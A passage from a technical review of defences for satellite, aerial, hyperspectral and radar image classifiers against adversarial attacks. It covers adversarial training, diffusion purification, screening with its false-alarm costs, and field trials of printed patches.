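On Salinas, S3ANet's clean accuracy fell by 0.02 points, while attack success fell from 23.6% to 10.8%. Across all 24 combinations of network and scene, clean accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points and rose more often than it fell. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of 9 points.

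The three plain convolutional networks in the test also kept their clean accuracy, so the context modules don't explain why the loss was small. Context also doesn't always help against attacks. On the Washington DC data without adversarial training, RCCA had 26.30% accuracy under attack, while all three plain networks had over 63%.

Spectral information can also help the attacker. Among the plain networks, SSFCN has a spectral and a spatial branch, while SpaFCN has only the spatial one. With standard training, SSFCN was less accurate than SpaFCN under attack on all four scenes. The gap was largest on Salinas, where SSFCN reached 9.54% and SpaFCN 58.15%.

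Without adversarial training, S3ANet kept 71% to 86% accuracy, which is surprisingly high at an attack budget that reduces the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 models to almost zero. Hyperspectral classes may be easier to separate, or the attack may have missed damaging changes. AutoAttack would be a useful check, but Zhang and colleagues could not run it on Salinas because it needed too much graphics memory.

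### RSAT's re-test

Zhang and colleagues also compared plain adversarial training with RSAT, which starts from clean pretraining and then uses a joint loss on clean and attacked images. The network was a ResNet-18, and the arrows run from plain adversarial training to RSAT:

| Scene | Clean (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia University | 97.09 → 86.82 | 75.33 → 28.83 | 72.85 → 25.22 |
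| Salinas | 87.19 → 99.64 | 86.40 → 62.90 | Not run |
| Houston | 92.50 → 95.84 | 34.20 → 6.16 | 27.52 → 3.58 |
| Washington DC | 88.14 → 94.25 | 77.92 → 40.04 | 77.77 → 36.91 |

RSAT had better clean accuracy on three of the four scenes but was much less robust on all four. On Pavia University, clean pretraining caused most of the drop in robustness. It alone lowered accuracy under PGD from 75.33% to 37.03%, while the joint loss alone lowered it to 63.21%.

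These results also show that hardening a hyperspectral classifier can substantially reduce its clean accuracy. RSAT's 99.64% on Salinas means that a ResNet-18 can label nearly every pixel there correctly, so plain adversarial training probably lowered the network's clean accuracy by at least 12 points.

### Errors that collapse into one class

After adversarial training, the networks' remaining errors on each hyperspectral scene were concentrated in one predicted class. On Pavia University, the networks mistook other classes, especially bare soil, for meadows. On Salinas, they mistook other classes for untrained grapes. Zhang and colleagues saw no such dominant class on EuroSAT or SAT-4.

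They explain the pattern by the angle between the average spectra of different classes:

$$\theta_{kl} = \cos^{-1}\left(\frac{\mu_k \cdot \mu_l}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|\mu_l\|}\right)$$

The angle between two classes' average spectra depends on the shape of the spectra. With two bands, for example, average spectra of (1, 2) and (2, 1) are 37 degrees apart, and doubling the brightness of either one leaves the angle unchanged. Attacks on the Pavia University dataset reduced the average angle between meadows and the other classes from 65.0 to 49.9 degrees, and between bare soil and the other classes from 70.7 to 54.2 degrees. The attacked spectra were also more jagged, and those of bare soil resembled vegetation.

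Class size may be a simpler explanation. Meadows and untrained grapes are the largest classes in their scenes, so a network will be right more often on average if it assigns uncertain pixels to them. EuroSAT's classes are similar in size, so none offers that advantage. Repeating the hyperspectral test with equal numbers of pixels per class would help separate the two explanations. Concentrated errors also occur in radar images. Xu and colleagues cite two studies in which attacked radar images mostly received the labels of a few classes.

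Whatever the cause, a map of Pavia could look mostly correct while much of its bare soil had become meadow.

### AT-HARL and AT-RA

Zhang and colleagues propose two remedies, intended as alternatives. AT-HARL adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \frac{L_c}{\theta_c} + \gamma \sum_{c} \frac{L_c}{N_c} \cdot \frac{1}{1-D_c}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_c$ is the loss on class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The first added term gives more weight to classes with a small average angle $\theta_c$ to the others. The second term divides by the number of examples, $N_c$, so rare classes count for more. It also depends on $D_c$, the share of all errors that went to class $c$ in the previous epoch.

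These are the ResNet-18 results, from plain adversarial training to AT-HARL:

| Scene | Clean (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia University | 97.09 → 97.94 | 75.33 → 81.92 | 72.85 → 76.91 |
| Salinas | 87.19 → 89.35 | 86.40 → 87.73 | Not run |
| Houston | 92.50 → 94.90 | 34.20 → 52.01 | 27.52 → 31.56 |
| Washington DC | 88.14 → 97.98 | 77.92 → 89.91 | 77.77 → 89.52 |

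Every figure improved, though on Houston an 18-point gain under PGD shrank to 4 points under AutoAttack.

The new loss terms may not have caused these gains. The first term gives bare soil more weight than meadows because bare soil has a larger angle, even though the errors are meadow pixels misclassified as bare soil. The factor $1/(1-D_c)$ also gives bare soil more weight. The two terms' weights are tiny, at 0.005 for $\beta$ and 0.00001 for $\gamma$, yet the second term alone raised clean accuracy on Washington DC by almost 10 points.

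Clean accuracy on Pavia University also varied erratically as $\beta$ changed. It was 96.67% without the first term, 90.71% at 0.001, 97.94% at 0.005 and 89.09% at 0.009. Random differences between training runs could cause these jumps, and repeated runs would show how much of the gain is real.

AT-RA changes the training images instead of weighting the classes. Before each attack, it applies two randomly chosen alterations, such as a rotation, a shift or a change in contrast. On the six hyperspectral networks, AT-RA raised accuracy under PGD by another 12 points on average and clean accuracy by about 1 point. No single alteration helped much, but accuracy rose as the list of possible alterations grew. AT-RA also trains on clean images, so the alterations may not account for the whole gain.

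The best AT-RA results are hard to believe without a stronger test. RCCA's accuracy on Pavia University was 98.33% on clean data and 97.40% under PGD, so fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

### Overlap between training and test pixels

Hyperspectral researchers often take training and test pixels from the same scene. The published code for SACNet and S3ANet picks 300 training pixels per class at random, and Qi and colleagues picked 200. Neighbouring pixels in a field have nearly the same spectrum, so many test pixels are nearly identical to training pixels.

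*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) found that 47.69% of test pixels touched a training pixel after a random split of the Salinas scene. Many classifiers also take in a patch around each pixel, which increases the overlap. In *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2026), the overlap between training and test patches of the same class rose from 23.28% with 5 × 5 patches to 77.02% with 19 × 19 patches. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Limited Data Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2022) reports overlap for more than 72% of validation and test data on Salinas, but only about 15% on a Pavia scene.

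Splitting training and test data at random can inflate clean accuracy a great deal. *Adaptive Band Selection for Hyperspectral Classification with Spatially Disjoint Evaluation* (2026) measured a 30.56-point gap between a random split and one that used separate blocks of the scene with a buffer between them. *A PyTorch Library for Hyperspectral Image Models* (2026) divided 24 scenes into separate regions and found that, without a buffer, a median of 23.5% of validation and test patches still shared pixels with training patches.

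Overlap between training and test pixels could also hide the loss of accuracy from hardening. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was accurate and robust on its training images, and the loss appeared only on new ones. If hyperspectral test pixels are nearly the same as training pixels, hardening should give high robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, which is what Zhang and colleagues found for their six networks. The risk of a hidden loss is especially high for networks that use the whole scene as context, because their input during training includes the test pixels, though not their labels.

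The near-zero losses in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of how well the hardened models would work in new places. A better test would be to attack both the standard and the hardened model on separate, buffered blocks, or on a scene that neither has seen.

### Contrastive training on radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. *FACTUAL* hardens a radar classifier with contrastive training, which arranges a network's features so that similar images lie close together. For image $i$, with features $f_i$, the loss is

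$$L_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{p} \log \frac{\sum_{a} s_{ia}}{s_{ip}}, \qquad s_{ij} = e^{f_i \cdot f_j/\tau}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the features of images $i$ and $j$ are. The sum over $p$ covers the $n_i$ other images of the same class, clean and attacked, and the sum over $a$ covers all images except $i$. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar images from dissimilar ones. The loss falls as $f_i$ moves closer to the features of its own class and away from the rest. A clean image of a tank and an attacked image of the same type of tank should therefore end up with similar features. The developer then adds a final layer to assign labels and trains the whole network on clean and attacked images.

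*FACTUAL* uses two attacks. One, PGD, can change every pixel in the image by up to 8 levels. The other adds three bright points to the target to imitate metal reflectors that someone could fix to a vehicle.

The tests used MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A standard ResNet-50 had 99.6% accuracy on clean images and 44.5% across the two attacks. *FACTUAL* had 99.7% on clean images and 94.4% across the attacks, so it cut attack success by about 90% without losing clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.6% under PGD alone and, if each attack supplied half of the attacked images, about 99% under the imitation reflectors.

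The network had trained on both kinds of attack, so these figures are weak evidence of its resistance to others. The comparison with earlier defences also favours *FACTUAL*, because it used a ResNet-50 and they used a ResNet-18. The earlier defence that did best under PGD had 95.09% clean and 80.92% robust accuracy. MSTAR is an easy test of how well a classifier handles new conditions, because the radar's angle above the horizontal changed by only two degrees, from 17 in the training images to 15 in the test images.

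An older experiment supports the idea but found much smaller gains. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) simulated radar images of four simple shapes and measured robustness as the smallest change, relative to the size of the image values, that altered the label. The standard model had 89.6% accuracy and needed a change of 2.01%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 87.1% and raised the change to 2.13%. Adding a loss that pulled similar targets together brought accuracy back to 88.9% and raised the change to 2.24%, though this 2.24% varied by 0.26 points between tests.

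### Must an attacker defeat both sensors?

A pattern painted on a vehicle to fool a colour camera may look quite different in infrared. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) trained a separate MobileNetV2 on each channel of VEDAI, a set of aerial images of nine kinds of vehicle. Accuracy on unattacked images was 76.4% for visible and 73.6% for infrared. They then tested how well attacks designed against one channel's model worked on the others.

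The infrared model resisted FGSM and a close variant when the attack came from another channel. But the other four attack types still worked against most channels, and Kalin and colleagues left defences against them to future work. They suggest that a vehicle under an adversarial cover would still give off a recognisable heat signature. This can't be tested on VEDAI, because its infrared band is near-infrared, which records reflected sunlight.

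Kalin and colleagues report no results for a classifier that combines the two sensors, so their experiment doesn't show whether an attacker must defeat both. That depends on how the system combines them. If one network receives all the channels together, corrupting one sensor's data may be enough to fool it, as it was in Armory's So2Sat test.

Averaging the outputs of two separate models has a similar weakness, because one model's confident error can outweigh the other's correct answer. Suppose the attacked visible-light model gives "car" 0.99 and "truck" 0.01, while the untouched infrared model correctly favours "truck", giving "car" 0.20 and "truck" 0.80. The average for "car" is 0.595, so the combined prediction is wrong even though the attacker affected only one sensor.

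An operator could instead accept a label only when both models agree. The attacker would then have to push both towards the same wrong label, which is hard with paint but much easier for someone who can edit both image files. This rule also lowers accuracy on clean images. Kalin and colleagues' two models would both be right on at most 73.6% of them, and on only about 56% if their errors were independent. The system would reject or mislabel the rest, and an attacker who fooled just one sensor could still make it reject an image.

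## Cleaning or screening images before classification

Operators who cannot retrain their classifier, perhaps because a supplier owns it or several systems depend on it, can still process each image before classification. Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes, while screening looks for signs of an attack and sends suspicious images to a person. Neither changes the classifier's weights, so only the added step can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Purification may blur or distort them, and screening may hold some of them back.

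### Adding noise and removing it

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi designed a purifier for overhead images, UAD-RS, which they describe in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*. They first train a diffusion model on unaltered images from the classifier's own dataset, so that it learns to remove random noise in many small steps. To purify an image, the operator mixes it with noise and then runs the model to take the noise out again. The mixing step is

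$$x_m = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_m}\; x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_m}\; \varepsilon$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the incoming image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $m$ is the noise level, counted in steps. The number $\bar\alpha_m$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $m$ rises. In the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, it is about 0.9 at step 100. An attacker's change of 8 levels then shrinks to 7.6 levels, while the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels. The noise hides the attacker's pattern, and the model's reconstruction should leave out most of that pattern because the training images contained no attacks.

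Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the edges and textures that the classifier needs. Yu and colleagues therefore try 12 noise levels, from 10 to 120 steps, on 100 attacked images. At each level, they compare the classifier's features for the purified images with its features for clean training images, using the Fréchet inception distance. For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this distance is

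$$d = (\mu_{\text{purified}} - \mu_{\text{clean}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{purified}} - \sigma_{\text{clean}})^2$$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on clean images. On purified images, these might be 3.0 and 1.5 after 20 steps, 2.3 and 1.2 after 60, and 2.8 and 0.6 after 120. The distances are 1.25, 0.13 and 0.80, so the operator would use 60 steps.

This procedure needs a batch of images that all carry the same kind of attack, but an operator doesn't know which incoming images an attacker has altered. If most of the batch is unaltered, the lowest noise level will probably score best, because unaltered images need no cleaning. The operator could use simulated attacks to choose the noise level in advance, but that level might be wrong for a real attack.

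### UAD-RS, PSGAN and TGDN

Yu and colleagues compared UAD-RS with two earlier defences for overhead images. One is the task-guided denoising network (TGDN), which Xu, Yu and Ghamisi introduced in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2022). They train it on pairs of clean and attacked images, with a loss that compares the denoised image with the clean one on pixel values, the classifier's features and the classifier's output probabilities.

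In *Perturbation-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (PSGAN), Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to generate attacks. PSGAN combines purification with adversarial training, so some of its protection may come from a hardened classifier rather than from purification.

A standard ResNet-18 had 96.38% clean accuracy on UC Merced. These are its accuracies on attacked images:

| Attack | No defence | PSGAN | TGDN | UAD-RS |
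|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.90% | 84.10% | 71.14% | 78.00% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.00% | 38.76% | 63.43% | 66.48% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.00% | 40.19% | 64.10% | 66.86% |
| Jitter | 6.28% | 80.19% | 74.76% | 80.48% |
| TPGD | 35.81% | 67.03% | 72.95% | 75.52% |
| Mixcut (black-box) | 8.28% | 33.14% | 50.38% | 54.19% |
| Mixup (black-box) | 3.62% | 25.90% | 46.19% | 48.95% |

Under the iterative version of FGSM, UAD-RS cut attack success from 100% to about 31%. PSGAN did better than UAD-RS under ordinary FGSM but was 28 points behind it under the iterative version. TGDN trailed UAD-RS by 2.6 to 6.9 points, and with 1,050 test images the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

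PSGAN looked stronger on AID. With the same type of network, it beat UAD-RS under all five white-box attacks, scoring 80.52% against UAD-RS's 66.52% under FGSM and 61.26% against 56.44% under iterative FGSM. UAD-RS was ahead only under Mixcut and Mixup.

TGDN's results vary so much between papers that its rank is uncertain. For a DenseNet-121 on AID under Mixcut, Yu and colleagues report 14.46% with TGDN and 31.54% with UAD-RS. The original TGDN paper reports 58.16% for the same type of network, dataset and attack. For a ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the original paper's figure is instead the lower one, at 9.90% compared with 50.38% in the later paper. The two papers used separately trained classifiers, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

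Learned denoising seems to work much better than simple processing. In Xu and colleagues' test of that DenseNet-121, JPEG compression raised accuracy under attack from 10.30% to only 16.52%.

### The accuracy of purified ordinary images

The 96.38% is the classifier's accuracy without purification. Yu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images purified with UAD-RS, and Xu and colleagues do not report it for TGDN. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this measure "purified clean" accuracy. An operator who cannot tell which tiles are attacked has to purify all of them, so this measure is needed to determine how much accuracy purification loses on clean images.

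UAD-RS reached 80.48% accuracy under the Jitter attack, and clean images purified at the same noise level should do at least as well. Purification therefore probably lowers this ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by 0 to 16 points. This rough range is too wide to show whether purification reduces accuracy less than adversarial training does.

Tests on everyday photographs suggest that purification lowers clean accuracy more when the classes are more alike. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) compared several purifiers on a network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, lowered this to 91.41%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the paper's own purifiers lowered accuracy from 81.55% to between 72.6% and 74.7%. Purification may also lower accuracy more on overhead datasets with several look-alike classes than on those with distinct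 ones.

*DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy falls as the purifier adds more noise, because the reconstruction becomes less faithful. Too little noise, however, makes the purifier easier to attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) observed that diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, while JPEG compression and blurring leave them nearly unchanged.

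A purifier can also fail on images unlike those in its training set. When Yu and colleagues trained UAD-RS on UC Merced and used it on AID, ResNet-18's accuracy under the iterative attack was 37.40%, compared with 56.44% when they trained the purifier on AID. They also warn that very bright pixels, common in some satellite images, lead to uneven denoising. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) states that, for ordinary images, a pretrained purifier can harm the classifier when the images differ from the training data, and that a standard test of clean accuracy won't reveal this. An operator who adds a region or sensor may therefore have to retrain the purifier even if the classifier works well on the new images.

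Purification also takes time, since the diffusion model runs once per denoising step, but this problem looks easier to solve. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps. With 100 steps, clean accuracy was 90.49% and robust accuracy was 45.83%. With a faster sampling method and only five steps, they were 92.38% and 42.16%.

### Attacks that account for the purifier

The white-box attacks on UAD-RS used the classifier's gradients but did not account for the purifier, so UAD-RS is untested against adaptive attacks, which do. Researchers have run adaptive attacks many times on diffusion purifiers for everyday photographs, and the older designs have done steadily worse.

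Early tests of diffusion purifiers were too weak. Computing the full gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so evaluators approximated it, often by treating the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains that this approximation works against compression and blurring but fails against diffusion purifiers, which change the image too much. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a stronger attack and found that existing purifiers did worse than adversarial training.

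The other reason is that each purification draws new noise, so the same attacked image may get the right label once and a wrong label the next time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single trial understates the risk if the attacker can submit the image again. An adversarial patch on the ground gets a new trial each time a satellite passes over it. If each purification fails 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten fails is 89%. A majority vote over the ten would rarely be wrong, but takes ten times the computing.

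In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected gradient errors in earlier tests and counted repeated trials. They argue that an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model itself, so that its output contains features of the wrong class. Their main test used 256 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8 levels. DiffPure had 89.06% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 17.19% when a single error in ten purifications counted as a failure. A majority vote raised robust accuracy to 39.45%.

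They then designed a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together because random noise easily masks changes to individual pixels but not smooth changes. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. These results are not directly comparable with those for attacks that cap each pixel's change at 8 levels, because this attack instead limits how different the image looks.

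*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) may explain these results. It found that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness hides the best direction of attack, and that they remove little of the attacker's change to the image.

Newer purifiers have held up better. TARO repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target built from several denoised versions. Versions made with heavy noise supply an outline that the attack has affected less, and those made with light noise restore detail. Clean accuracy was 82.28% when the outline dominated and 93.09% with a better balance. One version of TARO had 88.27% robust accuracy in the main test, where the attack approximated the gradient, but 71.09% under a stronger attack that used the full gradient. A variant that also uses a learned model of attackers' changes kept 87.50% under that attack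 and 90.10% under the low-frequency attack, where DiffPure had 0%.

Wesego and Rooshenas ran the two stronger tests on only 128 and 64 images, and earlier purifiers also looked strong until someone found a better attack. Still, the results are good enough to justify trying this type of purifier on overhead images and testing it with an attack on the whole system.

Recent work on overhead scenes has turned to cleaning the features inside the classifier. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* cleans both the image and these features, because small remnants of an attack can grow as they pass through the network. *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification* (2026) also cleans features, and reports good results on UC Merced, AID and RESISC45 against known and unknown attacks. Cleaning features requires access to the classifier's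 internal layers, so it is less suitable for operators who bought a sealed product.

### Screening by confidence

A screen flags images that may have been attacked, without changing them. Its detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images it flags.

The simplest screens use the classifier's own confidence. In *Lie to Me*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2022) set a separate threshold for each class, based on the confidence scores of original and attacked overhead images, because attacked images tend to receive the labels of certain classes. Separate thresholds should also help with look-alike classes. A threshold of 0.85 would flag few ordinary "beach" tiles if they nearly always score above 0.90, but it would flag a large share of ordinary "medium residential" tiles if many of those score about 0.60.

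*SafetyNet* (2017) rejects a tile if the ratio of its second-highest class probability to its highest is too high. A tile with 0.60 for "river" and 0.15 for "highway" has a ratio of 0.25. Attacks that make the smallest possible change tend to produce wrong labels with low confidence, so this rule can catch them. Attacks that produce high confidence are easier to detect by other means.

Requiring a minimum confidence score would not stop attacks that produce near-certain wrong labels, such as the airplane labelled "beach". An adaptive attacker can also keep adjusting the image until its score falls in the accepted range.

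Stricter screening thresholds catch more attacks but flag more clean images. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), which covers general images, sets its thresholds so that the screen may reject up to 10% of clean images.

### Detecting patches and manipulated images

A separate network can look for the attack directly. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, trained an object detector to find adversarial patches. He pasted ten patches from two academic papers onto 1,667 satellite images from RarePlanes, a dataset of aircraft, at random sizes and positions. On 1,029 test images, the detector scored an F1 of 0.999.

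If each test image contained one patch, that score means about two errors in total and a detection rate of at least 99.8%. Van Etten gives no separate false-alarm rate. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on 1,029 patch-free images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million tiles.

Van Etten concludes that patches this easy to find are not much of a concern. That is reasonable for these ten, but the detector was tested on the same patches it trained on. An attacker could design a new patch to fool both the detector and the classifier. Van Etten leaves such "stealthy" patches to later work.

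*Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, tested how well screening works across types of manipulation. The researchers trained 20 kinds of network to distinguish authentic satellite images from those altered by generative AI, small pixel changes or adversarial patches. The networks recognised patches and AI-generated changes fairly well when the test images resembled the training images. Their main weakness was confusing authentic images with those that had small pixel changes. They also did worse on new variants of the attacks and on images from other sources.

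Screening is weakest against attacks with small perturbation budgets, which most hardening research addresses. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more of these attacks but also flag many authentic images.

Better test data may help in detecting edited and generated scenes. *GDD* (2026) criticises two earlier collections of fake overhead images, each with millions of samples, for poor visual quality and for taking all their real images from one source. Its own collection uses several sources and newer generators, and detectors trained on it transfer better to other datasets. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) contains 60 carefully prepared images, half of them authentic. A set that small can reveal a bad detector but cannot establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector with no false alarms on 30 authentic images could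 still have a true rate of almost 10%.

### The cost of false alarms

Zaveri and Maiya's test had equal numbers of images in each category. In operation, nearly all tiles are ordinary, so even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. A million tiles of EuroSAT's size cover about 410,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than Germany. A screen with a 1% false-alarm rate would send 10,000 of those tiles to analysts, who would need 333 hours to check them at two minutes each.

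Suppose there are also 100 attacked tiles, and the screen detects 90 of them:

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary tiles flagged | Share of flagged tiles that are attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

At 1%, an analyst would check about 112 tiles for every real attack. Analysts who see so few real attacks may start to dismiss alerts, which would lower the whole system's detection rate.

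Clean accuracy doesn't reflect the screen's false alarms on ordinary tiles. The classifier gives each tile the same label with or without the screen, so its measured accuracy stays the same. If the operator counts only the tiles that pass, accuracy may appear to rise. For example, if a classifier is 96% accurate on a million ordinary tiles and a confidence screen rejects 10% of them, including half of the errors, accuracy on the remaining 900,000 tiles is 97.8%, but 100,000 tiles no longer have an automatic label. An evaluator should report the false-alarm rate, and the number of false alarms it implies per day, beside clean accuracy.

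An operator could limit both the loss of accuracy and the analysts' workload by purifying only the tiles that the screen flags and having the classifier label them again. If purification lowers accuracy by 10 points and the screen flags 1% of ordinary tiles, clean accuracy falls by only about 0.1 points, and analysts need to check only the tiles whose label changes. But any attack that the screen misses reaches the classifier unpurified, and subtle pixel changes are the hardest attacks for a screen to detect.

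## Printed patches, fog and unfamiliar places

The defences described so far mostly address small changes to an image file. In use, an overhead classifier is more likely to receive hazy images or images of a region unlike its training data, and an attacker who can't access the file has to alter the scene. Researchers have rarely tested hardened models under these conditions, so most of the evidence comes from standard models. The field trials with printed patches all used object detectors rather than classifiers.

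### A printed patch in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patches on a desert property in Kern County, California. Most of the researchers worked at RAND, a US policy research organisation. They used a drone to film a Jeep driving round the property in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main patches were 4-foot (1.2-metre) squares of matte paper.

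They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. One had trained only on everyday photographs and failed on overhead images even without a patch. The other three had also trained on satellite images (xView), aerial photographs of cars (COWC) or drone images of a military vehicle in the California desert (OATML). Before filming, the researchers pasted patches digitally into each dataset's test images. These are the mean average precision scores, from 0 to 1:

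| Detector's extra training | No patch | Random pattern, 320 pixels wide | Designed patch, 160 pixels | Designed patch, 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| COWC | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| OATML | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

In the last row, precision collapsed because the large patch caused many false detections. The detector still found nearly all the vehicles. Average recall, which measures how many real objects the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

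Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in their outdoor footage in which a patch worked. The detector kept drawing a box round the Jeep and drew no false boxes on the patch. They judged the footage by eye and gave no detection rates for it, so there is no physical detection rate to compare with the digital scores.

They then looked for the cause. A printing fault or the desert background is unlikely, because the printed patches produced false detections when photographed close up with a phone, and digital patches pasted into the desert footage also worked. They suspect that scale was the cause. In one digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack completely, and printing changed the scale far more than that. At xView's resolution, a 160-pixel patch covers 48 metres of ground, 40 times the width of the printed sheet. If the drone's camera took in a strip 150 to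 200 metres wide, the sheet was about 12 to 16 pixels across in the video.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that these attacks are much harder to carry out than digital tests suggest, and that the real-world threat "may be overstated". They add that simple camouflage already exists and is easier to use. Their evidence is good for the patches they made, but an attacker could make better ones. Only one patch was trained at varying sizes, from half to double the original, a small range compared with the change that printing caused. The xView detector, which produced the paper's example frames, was also weak, scoring 0.05 on its own test images compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model from xView's organisers. The researchers accept that other attacks or better detectors could change the result.

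### Trials in which physical attacks worked

Du, Chen and colleagues had more success with sheets of about the same size in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They filmed real cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some cars had a patch measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roof. Others stood between three printed strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long.

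The detector, YOLOv3, gives each box an objectness score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object. Du and colleagues measured how far the patches lowered that score:

| Place and patch | Fall outdoors | Fall in digital test | Fall from a random pattern, digital test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 66–80% | 71% | 29% |
| Side street, around the car | 25–57% | 81% | 22% |
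| Car park, roof | 25–79% | 88% | 51% |

In the side street, roof patches worked about as well outdoors as in the digital test, but the strips worked less well, perhaps because their effect depends on exactly where the car stands. The car park results are less convincing because the score for two of the three cars fell by 49% and 25%, no more than it fell with a random pattern in the digital test. Du and colleagues report no outdoor test with a printed random pattern, so some of the effect may come simply from covering the roof.

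A lower score also doesn't always hide the car from the detector. If a detector reports only boxes that score at least 0.5, it misses a car whose score falls 50% from 0.9, to 0.45, but still reports the car if the score falls 25%, to about 0.68.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital results for the same two patch designs but takes its outdoor figures from Du and colleagues. Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56.22%. A random pattern on the vehicle's roof lowered it to 20.01%, and a designed patch lowered it to 5.98%. Covering the roof with any pattern therefore accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost to the designed patch. Simulated weather without a patch lowered the score to 34.15%.

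A third set of trials used 1:400 scale model aircraft. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, recorded how confidently 20 detectors recognised 18 aircraft. Patches from two older methods had a small effect. A method introduced in *CBA* (2023) had a larger one. It leaves the aircraft uncovered and prints the pattern on the background around them. When the background was designed against the detector being tested, ten of the 20 detectors found no aircraft. A background designed against one small detector also hid every aircraft from seven others, so the attacker did not always need to know which detector was in use.

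This attack would be harder at full size than it looks at this scale. At 1:400, a sheet of A4 paper represents an area of about 119 by 84 metres. A full-size version would have to cover much of an airport apron and stay clean and flat enough to work.

### Why the trials disagree

| | Desert trial | Street and car park | Scale aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing distance | Mostly about 120 m | 40 m and 60 m | Scale model |
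| Images used to design the patch | Public datasets | Photographs of the same two places | Public dataset |
| Area altered | 1.2 m square | Car roof, or strips around the car | Background around each aircraft |
| Outcome | No visible effect | Scores fell by 25–80% | Half the detectors found nothing |

Du and colleagues gave their attacker several advantages. They designed each patch on hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it, and matched its digital size to its printed size. They also varied the size, angle, brightness and contrast during design. Their attack was designed specifically to hide cars, while the desert attack was designed to increase the detector's total error and mostly produced false boxes.

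No trial changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The evidence is strongest for scale, because of the resizing test. Designing on photographs of the same place can't be essential, since the aircraft backgrounds came from a public dataset, but those backgrounds also altered far more of the scene.

A site owner who knows the detector and the viewing height can probably reduce detection from a low-flying drone. There is much weaker evidence that a generic printed sheet would do so, and none of these trials used images from an actual satellite.

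### What carries over to classifiers

There seem to be no published field trials of printed patches against classifiers that label whole tiles. Mei and colleagues' survey lists 16 papers on attacks against overhead image classifiers, and all describe digital attacks.

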